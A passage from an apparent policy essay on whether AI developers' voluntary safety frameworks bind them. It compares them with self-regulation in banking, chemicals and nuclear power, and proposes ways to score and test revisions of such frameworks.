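So far we have assumed that a company gives something up by following a framework. Older research on regulation and organisations suggests that firms may want a framework for other reasons, and may get much of what they want from it without changing their practice.

One reason is to prevent government regulation. Citizens who want a new law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, and Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that firms can discourage them by volunteering enough restraint that the campaign is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If firms volunteer measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 7 instead of 6, and the firms escape the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues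 worked out conditions under which such self-regulation leaves everyone better off. They also found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups rose, and they took rising membership as a sign that regulation had become more likely.

But the public has to judge the voluntary measures correctly. If measures that look as if they are worth 7 are really worth 2, nobody campaigns and the public ends up 4 worse off than with the law. Firms might also drop the measures once the campaigners have stopped. De Bettignies and Robinson describe a more cynical strategy, in which firms lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from being "good citizens" who do better than the rules require. They find this strategy profitable only in some settings.

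California now requires large frontier developers to have a framework, so they haven't avoided regulation entirely. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation, but he acknowledges that lawmakers haven't come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Companies therefore help decide what compliance means.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened in American employment law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarising her 1992 article, explains that the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that managers' ideas of compliance spread between organisations and then influenced how courts interpreted the law.

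In a review of the book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues that ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and the presence of legal intermediaries encourage symbolic compliance, which means adopting the documents and offices a rule calls for while leaving practice largely unchanged. AI frameworks meet all three conditions to some degree. Their key terms are vague, nobody can count the catastrophes they have prevented, and consultants and certifiers sell advice on how to satisfy them.

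Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because society considers them proper, and gain legitimacy from them whether or not they are effective. Following the procedures closely would often interfere with daily work, so organisations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The pharmacy chain, for example, could appoint an AI risk officer and hold quarterly committee meetings, while the chatbot team changed the product every week without consulting the officer or the committee.

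Such organisations also try to limit inspection, which would expose the gap. Boards, accrediting agencies and government bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan expected this to be most common where outsiders struggle to evaluate results. Safety work fits that description well, because outsiders can't easily tell a developer that prevented a disaster from one that was never going to cause one.

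Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud, and they took no position on whether society loses overall. Staff who believe in the procedures may work hard behind the scenes to get good results. A gap between a framework and daily practice is therefore a reason to look more closely at a company, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

Michael Power, an accounting professor, was more worried about where an organisation directs its attention. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004), he distinguished the primary risk that a company's accounts are wrong from the secondary risk that its auditor loses money or reputation. He thought it rational for each auditor to manage the secondary risk, but he warned of the consequences for society if professions that handle risks for others become preoccupied with protecting themselves.

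For an AI developer, the primary risk might be that a model helps someone build a weapon, and the secondary risk that the public blames the company. Good safeguards reduce both. But reducing one may not reduce the other when a harm would be hard to trace to a particular model, or when a worrying test would leave a written record that a court could read. A company that cared only about blame might prefer not to run that test. Power conceded that for a business whose main asset is its reputation, damage to that reputation may be the primary risk. Even so, a company's concern for its reputation does little to protect people whose injuries never reach the news.

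Critics of the technology industry often call such behaviour ethics washing, meaning the use of ethical language or institutions to look responsible, often to avoid regulation. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Bietti (2020) agrees that ethics washing is increasing. But she also objects to "ethics bashing", which reduces ethics to ethics boards, self-governance schemes and the like, and then dismisses it along with them. For her, ethics is a way of asking whether a practice is justified, and it can be used to criticise self-regulation as well as to defend it. Even the accusation of ethics washing depends on an ethical judgement that the company owes people more than it is giving them.

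Harcourt (2026) argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that complaints about AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values it embodies. Customers similarly share responsibility for the race between developers, because those who always switch to the newest model help to make relaxing worth 4 points.

### What a kept promise can earn

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can reply that the market and the law already penalize a company that breaks its commitments. If those penalties exceed the gain from relaxing the commitments, the company will keep them out of self-interest.

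The most obvious risk of bending a framework is damage to the company's reputation. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's pause commitment made it riskier for the company to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, since a breach would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators. Staff may also care whether the company keeps its commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in his comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples. If he is right, a company that breaks such a promise risks fewer resignations than its critics suppose.

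Customers, insurers and courts can also give a company reasons to follow its framework. The pharmacy chain would have good reason to avoid a model supplier with a record of broken safety promises, because it would have to answer to its own customers for a dangerous reply. A developer facing a lawsuit would much rather show that it had followed its framework than explain why it hadn't. Power noted that organisations had come to see good internal controls as a way to reduce their insurance. These incentives are strongest for harms that fall on customers or that a court can trace, and much weaker for a small contribution to a disaster that several companies' models made more likely. Liability can also discourage candour. Power observed that auditors were reluctant to give public opinions on how effective a company's controls were, because they feared being liable for those opinions.

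Karnofsky also provides the best evidence that a framework can change daily work. Anthropic wanted its models to refuse to help with chemical or biological weapons even when people used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers had to develop filters, and engineers had to run them cheaply in the company's products. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner platforms to apply the same rules. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like its framework.

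He credits the leadership's public commitment to the goal. Everyone knew about it, so anyone who endangered the goal would meet resistance. After Anthropic published a report on the safeguards, staff who proposed to change them were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is the opposite of decoupling, but it is one insider's account of one success, and he isn't sure that the result was worth all the effort. Still, it suggests that embarrassment can affect behavior inside a company even when no outsider enforces the promise.

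Mowshowitz expects much less restraint when a whole release is at stake. He predicts that Anthropic will release its models almost regardless of which safeguards are ready, and says he will publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever takes a long pause at significant cost.

### The case for flexibility

Some departures from the strict text of a framework make people safer. Bamberger (2006) explains that regulators often leave complex risks to the judgement of the firms they regulate because these risks arise from several factors at once and vary between firms. A developer's engineers know more than an outside official about how their model behaves and which safeguards would interfere with one another. The technology also changes faster than most rules, so a measure that made sense when it was written may be a poor use of money two years later.

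Suppose a framework requires a $10 million measure that removes 1% of a risk, and engineers then discover a $1 million measure that removes 5%. If its budget is limited, a company that follows the text will be less safe than one that is free to change it. Karnofsky thinks something like this may have happened at Anthropic. The framework led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

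He also warns that staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. He would rather get the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and he thinks the most useful commitments are ambitious but achievable.

A manager who is free to choose the better measure is also free to choose neither. Karnofsky admits this, and hopes that outsiders will put pressure on companies by comparing their published reports. His argument for flexibility is most persuasive when it is hard to predict which safeguards will be needed and a company can be trusted to choose them even when its profits are at stake. Strict commitments make most sense in the opposite case. In frontier AI, prediction is hard and many critics have little trust in the companies, so each side can point to a real weakness in the other's solution.

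Management-based regulation is a possible compromise, in which the law requires firms to plan how they will achieve a public goal but gives them flexibility in the means. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, used cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to argue that it can be effective. The approach also demands a lot of the government, because regulators have to intervene at several stages and "good management" is an ambiguous standard. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, were more cautious, concluding that such strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on them.

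This research supports letting companies choose the means when a public authority has set the goal and can check the plan. A developer with a purely voluntary framework chooses both the goal and the means, and can change either without anyone's approval.

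## What happened when firms in other industries set their own risk rules?

Banks and chemical companies have set some of their own risk rules for decades, and both leave better records than AI developers do. Banks record which borrowers default, and American factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. Researchers have compared these records with what the firms predicted or promised.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

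A bank lends mostly other people's money. The shareholders' own money, called capital, absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. Shareholders often prefer to put in less, because the same profit then gives them a higher return. If the bank fails, depositors, taxpayers and other banks may bear much of the cost.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international minimum for bank capital. Its 1988 rules required a bank to hold capital equal to 8% of its loans, after weighting each loan by a figure that regulators had fixed for its type. Ordinary loans to companies counted in full, so a bank with €100 million of them needed €8 million of capital, whether the borrowers were sound or close to bankruptcy. The bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital.

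In 2004 the committee offered banks another method. The bank builds a statistical model that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and its supervisor examines and approves the model. A formula written by the regulators then converts the estimate into a risk weight, and the bank holds 8% of the weighted amount in capital. If a bank estimates a 1% chance of default on €100 million of company loans, it needs about €7.4 million of capital under the committee's standard assumptions about the length of the loans and the losses on a default. If it estimates 0.5% for the same loans, it needs about €5.6 million, or €1.8 million less.

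Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual German loans to see what banks did with this freedom. Germany introduced the method in 2007, but banks moved to it one portfolio at a time. The three economists explain in a brief for the Cato Institute that supervisors delayed approving each model until they felt comfortable with its reliability. Because the move was gradual, the economists could compare portfolios that had already moved with those still under the fixed weights.

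The banks reported lower risk for the portfolios that had moved to the new method, but those loans were not safer. In a 2015 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates, or five to ten more defaults per 1,000 loans than the banks had predicted. Loans made under the new method also defaulted more often than the others, although they carried lower risk weights. *The limits of model-based regulation*, an even earlier version, adds that banks charged higher interest on these loans. The banks therefore probably had a fair idea of the real risk.

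The main doubt is whether the banks were gaming the rules or just mistaken. The financial crisis came soon after the change, and a model built on data from calmer years could have failed to predict it without any manipulation. The portfolios that moved first were also not chosen at random. But the portfolios that had not yet moved went through the same crisis, and the underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest error would not obviously produce.

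Outsiders have had little other evidence to rely on. Thiele writes in *PD Model Backtesting in the Spotlight* that, for most of the past two decades, the evidence on how well these models predicted defaults stayed in banks' internal reports and confidential supervisory channels. Staff at the European Banking Authority did not publish a systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes until April 2026.

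### Chemical plants without sanctions

The American chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

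Each company assessed itself every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the best-known study of the programme. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

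King and Lenox collected the emissions data that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, a difference that was statistically significant until King and Lenox controlled for the fixed characteristics of each firm or plant. With those controls, the test could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the study period, and few did. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped, and weaker reason to think it did harm.

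Over the same period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Comparing members with non-members shows that Responsible Care can explain little of that fall, though a company could truthfully have cited the figure in a brochure about the programme. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have shifted their attention to non-members.

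Companies that polluted heavily may have joined to protect their reputations, which could make the programme look ineffective even if it reduced their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They predicted membership from factors that should not directly affect a particular plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants and whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals roughly four years of average reductions.

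The size of the effect is less certain than that estimate suggests. In an earlier draft with a somewhat smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's main estimate was an increase of about 5% in pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The only finding common to both versions is that the programme did not cut pollution by much. Members' innovations may also have spread to non-members and made both groups cleaner, which a comparison between the groups would miss.

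Accidents are a partial exception. In a separate study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found that the early programme improved members' safety. The industry created Responsible Care in response to an accident, and plant managers may have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution code. Companies may also have had a stronger incentive to prevent accidents, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and injures their own staff, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

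### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association was replacing the old codes. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry's reply to King and Lenox, which pointed to "a modernized management system" and a new security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 members also had to hire accredited auditors to certify their management systems, with all audits due by the end of 2007. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

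The emissions data show little of that promise. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

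One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them. The standard set no limit on emissions, so a company with a modest goal could pass, just as the retailer with a tolerance of 0.70 could pass an audit of its hiring tool.

There are other explanations. Members knew from 2002 that certification was coming, so some may have improved before 2005, which would make the later change look smaller. The programme also had less to add by then, because the law already required most of its original activities. In a 2013 draft of their study, Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

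### An audited standard with better results

ISO 14001 is an environmental standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one of the two bodies that published the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001. The two standards work in much the same way. Under ISO 14001, a facility reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, assigns responsibilities and arranges to correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but ISO strongly encourages certification by an outside auditor, with a new audit every year. Any firm can join, even one with a poor record, and a certified plant doesn't have to prove that it pollutes less or breaks fewer laws.

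*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified plants obeyed the law better than they would have without the standard, even though this arrangement seemed likely to repeat the results of Responsible Care. The study covered 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which government regulators listed a plant as out of compliance. After allowing for factors including each plant's earlier record, inspections, size and industry, it estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by about 7% of the year, or 25 days.

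Most of this result depends on a statistical adjustment. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and other plants 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. The estimate grows to 25 days because Potoski and Prakash corrected for which plants seek certification. Plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek it, while those with perfect or terrible records mostly did not. The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that a plant's emissions affect its legal record only by changing how likely it is to seek certification. If dirtier plants also break the rules more often for other reasons, the 25-day estimate could be wrong. Potoski and Prakash report that their results did not depend on this assumption, and several other statistical models also linked certification to better compliance.

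They aren't certain why it worked, but they suspect that the standard helped managers who had broken rules out of ignorance, and that the yearly audit deterred those who would otherwise have shirked. Plant managers and regulators repeatedly mentioned the audit in interviews. The cost may also have put off companies that wanted only the logo, since setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

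The evidence on pollution is less consistent. Prakash and Potoski conclude in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that members pollute less on average and also comply better. The 2013 review by Vidovic and colleagues includes other work that supports them, but also a study in which certification signalled a firm's management efforts to outsiders and had no link with lower emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research that found certified paper mills in Quebec polluted more. The best-supported benefit of ISO 14001 is therefore compliance with rules that a government had already written and was enforcing.

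### Why some programmes did better

Outside checks don't explain the whole pattern. Supervisors approved the German banks' models, and auditors certified the chemical companies after 2005. Both were judging methods, and a company can use a respectable method and still get the answer it wants. Clean-air regulators instead judged whether a plant was breaking a rule, and they could fine it.

The American nuclear industry combined these features. Its companies run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The case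 shows how a voluntary body can draw on a regulator's power, but the evidence that the institute reduced risk is one scholar's assessment of one industry, without a comparison group like those in the chemical studies.

| Programme | What outsiders checked | Penalty behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German banks' own risk models | The model, before approval | Supervisors could withhold approval | Defaults 0.5 to 1 percentage points above estimates |
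| Responsible Care before certification | Nothing | Expulsion, never used | No clear cut in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care after certification | The management system | Loss of certification and membership | No discernible effect on emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 in the United States | The management system, with regulators checking legal compliance | Government fines for breaking the law | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance |
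| Nuclear power institute | The plant's operations | The regulator could shut the plant | Successful, in Rees's judgement |

Five programmes are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since the industries differ in so many other ways. The accident results show that a programme can do some good without audits or sanctions, perhaps when the firm itself stands to lose from the harm. Still, the programmes with better results mostly had someone outside the firm who could observe the result and impose consequences if it was bad. King and Lenox similarly proposed that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders".

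They also identified a reason a trade association makes a poor substitute. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they depend on, but the chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, which an association can improve by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution.

### How far the evidence carries to AI

The comparison works best for everyday uses of AI, where harms happen often enough to be counted. If many retailers used AI hiring tools and had to report their pass rates, a researcher could compare retailers that have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with those that don't, much as Potoski and Prakash did with factories. Their result gives some reason to hope that certified retailers would comply better with discrimination law. It gives much less reason to expect an improvement where no law sets a standard, and Potoski and Prakash explicitly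 do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if the mandatory rules were weaker.

Severe harms from frontier models are much harder to study. King and Lenox left accidents out of their analysis because such rare events reveal little about a company's performance. Suppose each of twelve developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and the chances are independent. Even if their frameworks do nothing, the chance of a decade without a disaster is 30%. If the frameworks halve the risk, that chance rises to 55%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the frameworks had worked, and it would be unacceptable to wait for disasters to learn whether they had failed.

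A comparison group would also be hard to find. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Most leading AI developers published their frameworks within about two years of each other, and developers without a framework differ from them in many other ways. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law had required chemical plants to report their emissions since 1987, before Responsible Care began. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

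The German banks are the closest parallel to a developer that tests its own models. Both estimate a risk, and a higher estimate obliges them to pay for more protection. But a bank's error shows up when borrowers stop paying, usually within a few years. A developer that wrongly places a model below a capability threshold may never find out, because nobody misuses the model or because investigators can't trace the harm to it. If banks underreported risks that would later appear in their own accounts, developers' estimates deserve at least as much suspicion.

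Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in one encouraging way, since a handful of companies run most of it and each could suffer from another's accident. But government regulation limited competition between the power companies when the nuclear institute did its work, while AI developers compete hard for customers.

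## What evidence would show that tailoring weakens a commitment?

AI developers leave fewer records than the German banks did, so their critics usually start with a framework's text and point to a clause that has become looser. But the charge that a company tailored its framework for profit, at other people's expense, contains four separate claims:

1. The duty became weaker.
2. The company acted differently from how it would have acted under the old duty.
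3. Commercial interest was the reason for the change.
4. The risk to other people rose.

Suppose the pharmacy chain deletes the test of 500 medicine questions from its published framework. Comparing the two versions shows that the written duty became weaker, but not whether the deletion changed what staff do, why the chain made the change, or whether customers are worse off. Staff may still run the test, or they may have stopped a year earlier, so that the deletion only brought the document into line with practice. If they stopped because of the deletion, the chain may have wanted to save money, or it may have found that the test no longer caught anything. If the test was useless, customers are no worse off, even if the chain dropped it to save money.

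Comparing a developer's conduct before and after it revises its framework can also mislead. If a developer releases a model every spring, another release this spring looks like no change, even if the revision allowed a release that the old framework would have held back.

Someone can think each claim is likely and still think the whole charge is unlikely. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a duty became weaker. If it did, she thinks there is a 70% chance that this affected conduct. If it affected conduct, she puts the chance of a commercial motive at 60%, and given that motive, the chance that risk rose at 60%. She should then be about 23% confident in the whole charge (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). But not every complaint depends on all four claims. An employee who joined a company because of a promise can object as soon as the company weakens it.

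### Innocent reasons for a looser clause

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may loosen a commitment because it has learned that the original was poorly calibrated. The developer may even strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public document. Each of these innocent explanations should leave some evidence, as it would if the pharmacy chain dropped its test.

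| Explanation | What happened at the pharmacy chain | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | In two years the test found no fault that the pharmacists had missed | Test results that predate the proposal to drop it |
| A corrected mistake | The 500 questions were about medicines the chain doesn't sell | The chain's product list from that time |
| A new type of risk | Customers began to upload photos of prescriptions, so staff tested those instead | Staff hours that moved to the new tests |
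| A better safeguard | A pharmacist now approves every answer about medicines | Fewer dangerous answers reaching customers |
| Self-serving tailoring | A manager wanted to save the cost of the test | A cost estimate that prompted the change, with nothing in the test's place |

More than one row can be true. *Understanding Process Tracing*, by the political scientist Collier (2011), describes a method for finding the causes of a single event, and a 2019 addendum adds that rival explanations need not exclude one another. The chain may have learned that the test found little and also have been glad to stop paying for it. One way to separate the two motives is to check whether the chain also acted on lessons that cost money. If the same two years of testing exposed a gap that was expensive to close, and the chain closed it, learning is a credible explanation. It is much less credible if the chain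 acted only on the lesson that saved money.

### Scoring a clause

Readers need a common scale for commitment strength to compare versions fairly. In political science, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott et al., 2000) provides a similar scale for international agreements, based on how far they bind states, how precisely they define the required conduct, and how much authority they give to third parties. A simple scale for AI frameworks could give each clause 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five elements.

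| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company picks the cases | Covers some cases where the risk arises | Covers all of them |
| Precision | Outsiders could not recognise a breach | Some key terms are clear | Outsiders could recognise any breach |
| Conditions | The company can excuse itself | Exceptions only for events that outsiders can verify | No exceptions |
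| Checks | None | The company's own staff | Someone independent |
| Consequences | None stated | The company must respond, but largely chooses how | The product waits until the company fixes the fault |

Suppose the pharmacy chain's framework originally contained this clause:

> Before every update, we will ask the chatbot 500 questions about medicines, and an outside pharmacist will mark the answers. If more than two are dangerous, the update will not go live until we have fixed the fault.

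A year later the chain replaces it:

> Before every major update, we will test the chatbot thoroughly on medicines and other health products, and our clinical team will review the results. If the results are unsatisfactory, we will delay the update where commercially practicable.

Two coders score both versions without consulting each other.

| Element | Old, coder A | Old, coder B | New, coder A | New, coder B |
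|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Consequences | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Coder B took a point off the old clause because it doesn't define "dangerous", and gave the new clause zero for scope because the chain decides which updates are "major". Even so, both coders scored the new clause six points lower than the old one.

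The two coders gave the same score in 8 of 10 cases, but two people scoring at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa, which medical researchers also use, corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the formula. Coder A gave two 0s, four 1s and four 2s, while coder B gave three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. If they had assigned those scores at random, they would have agreed (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 34% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ten scores are far too few for a reliable figure. If coder B had changed one score, giving the new clause 0 for consequences, kappa would have dropped to 0.56.

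In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), two people scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But the companies ended up with about half the available points. If each scorer also awarded about half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges, so a low kappa can be a sign of an imprecise commitment.

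A total score can also hide the most important change. If the chain kept its old clause but added "unless we judge otherwise", coder A would take off two points for conditions and still give it 7 out of 10, even though the clause would no longer bind the chain. Coders should therefore report the five scores separately. They should also record whether any number in the clause goes up or down. If the chain raised its limit from two dangerous answers to fifty, the clause would be just as precise, so its total would not change. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own scoring of frameworks, where a developer can earn a good mark for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model.

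### Comparing successive versions

Coders can extend this method to every version of a framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, did something similar for twelve pairs of successive versions, using categories instead of points. Zhu traced each commitment into the next version and classified it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document. A change counted only if it altered the duty itself, for example by changing who must act, what triggers the duty or what happens after a bad result.

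The results of such a study depend partly on how it counts changes. Zhu classified a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. The scope of the pharmacy's clause changed in this way, since it now covers more products but fewer updates. Zhu also left new commitments out of the share of changes that weakened a framework, so that figure would include the one duty a company loosened but not the three it added. Both choices are defensible, but readers should also see the results under other rules.

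Coders who distrust a company may interpret its ambiguous revisions as weakenings. In a blind study, coders would see the two versions in random order, without names or dates, and judge which one is stricter. In Zhu's narrower blind check, the coders re-examined 249 disputed cases without seeing the earlier codes, but they saw the documents and the companies' own accounts of the changes. The coders were language models from Anthropic's Claude family, and some of the frameworks they coded were Anthropic's. They agreed closely about which way most commitments had moved, which suggests that the coding rules are clear. Nobody has yet shown that independent human readers would agree with them.

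Even perfect coding shows only that the duty became weaker. A consistent direction over many revisions seems to show something more. Suppose 9 of 10 revisions loosened a framework. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of revisions. One of these has ten loosenings and ten have exactly nine, so the chance of nine or more is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

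But this result rules out only an equal chance of loosening and tightening, and honest revisions may not be evenly split. Zhu notes that no theory predicts equal numbers. Developers wrote their first frameworks with little experience and may have promised too much, in which case they would mostly loosen them as they learned. If honest companies loosened 70% of the time, the chance of nine or more loosenings in ten would be 15%. Honest companies could also mostly tighten their frameworks, if the first drafts were vague and experience made them more specific.

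Revisions are not independent either. Developers copy one another's wording and respond to the same laws, and one team may write several revisions with the same aim. If the ten revisions came in five pairs, and both revisions in a pair always changed in the same direction, nine or more could loosen only if all ten did. The chance of that is 1 in 32, about three times the result of the simple calculation. Counting clauses instead of revisions makes this problem worse, because one management decision can loosen twenty clauses at once.

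### Timing and pressure

The timing of a revision can link it to commercial aims. It looks bad if a developer raises a threshold three weeks before launching a model that would have crossed the old one, but the timing could be a coincidence. If a company launches four models a year, 120 days of the year are within 30 days of its next launch, so a revision on a random date has a 33% chance of falling in one of those periods. Three loosening revisions in a row would all do so by chance only about 4% of the time.

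A careful company might also revise its framework shortly before a launch, because that is when new test results arrive. Researchers should compare revisions that loosen the framework with those that tighten it. If only the loosening ones cluster before launches, routine pre-launch review does not explain the pattern well. Revisions around a funding round are also ambiguous, since a company may be dropping an expensive promise to please investors or just tidying up its policies for them. A new law can make every developer rewrite its framework in the same month, whatever its finances. Publication dates can mislead too, because the company may have decided on the change months earlier. Researchers also need archived copies, since Zhu found nine files whose text companies had changed while keeping the same label or web address.

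Companies under less commercial pressure can serve as a comparison group, as the banks with less to gain did. Suppose the average clause score falls from 7 to 5 at developers with a model ready to sell, and from 6 to 5.5 at developers without one. If both groups learned the same lessons, learning explains half a point of the first group's 2-point fall, and commercial pressure may explain the other 1.5. That assumption is doubtful, because a developer with a more capable model faces different risks and learns different things from testing it.

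Comparing only the two groups' current scores would be a worse test, because the company with the strictest framework may never have had to follow it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### Promises that cost something

A company that keeps nearly all its promises may have made easy ones. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this point about treaties with a story about school orchestras. A school-board member who supported cutting rehearsals counts the mistakes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues propose judging a treaty by its depth, which is how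 much it changes what states do compared with what they would have done without it.

Evidence would come from cases in which a framework forbids something profitable. Suppose a developer keeps 19 of its 20 promises. If 18 of them cost it almost nothing and it broke one of the other two, its overall record is 95% but its record on costly promises is 50%. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a launch. To test this fairly, researchers should choose cases before they know the outcomes, for example by listing every model that reached a capability threshold. Otherwise they will overestimate how often companies break their commitments, because a launch makes news, unlike a model that a company quietly holds back.

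A developer that keeps its promise to test its models might have tested them anyway, in which case weakening the promise won't change what it does. Research on treaties has dealt with a similar problem. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined whether states comply with treaties because the treaties bind them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argued in reply that a treaty can both constrain and screen. For AI developers, evidence of how a company behaved before it made a promise would help show whether the promise mattered, as would evidence about similar companies that never made one. Wang and colleagues could not determine whether the White House pledges changed companies' behaviour, because they scored only what companies had disclosed. They recommended that signatories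 report what they had done to meet each pledge.

### Internal documents

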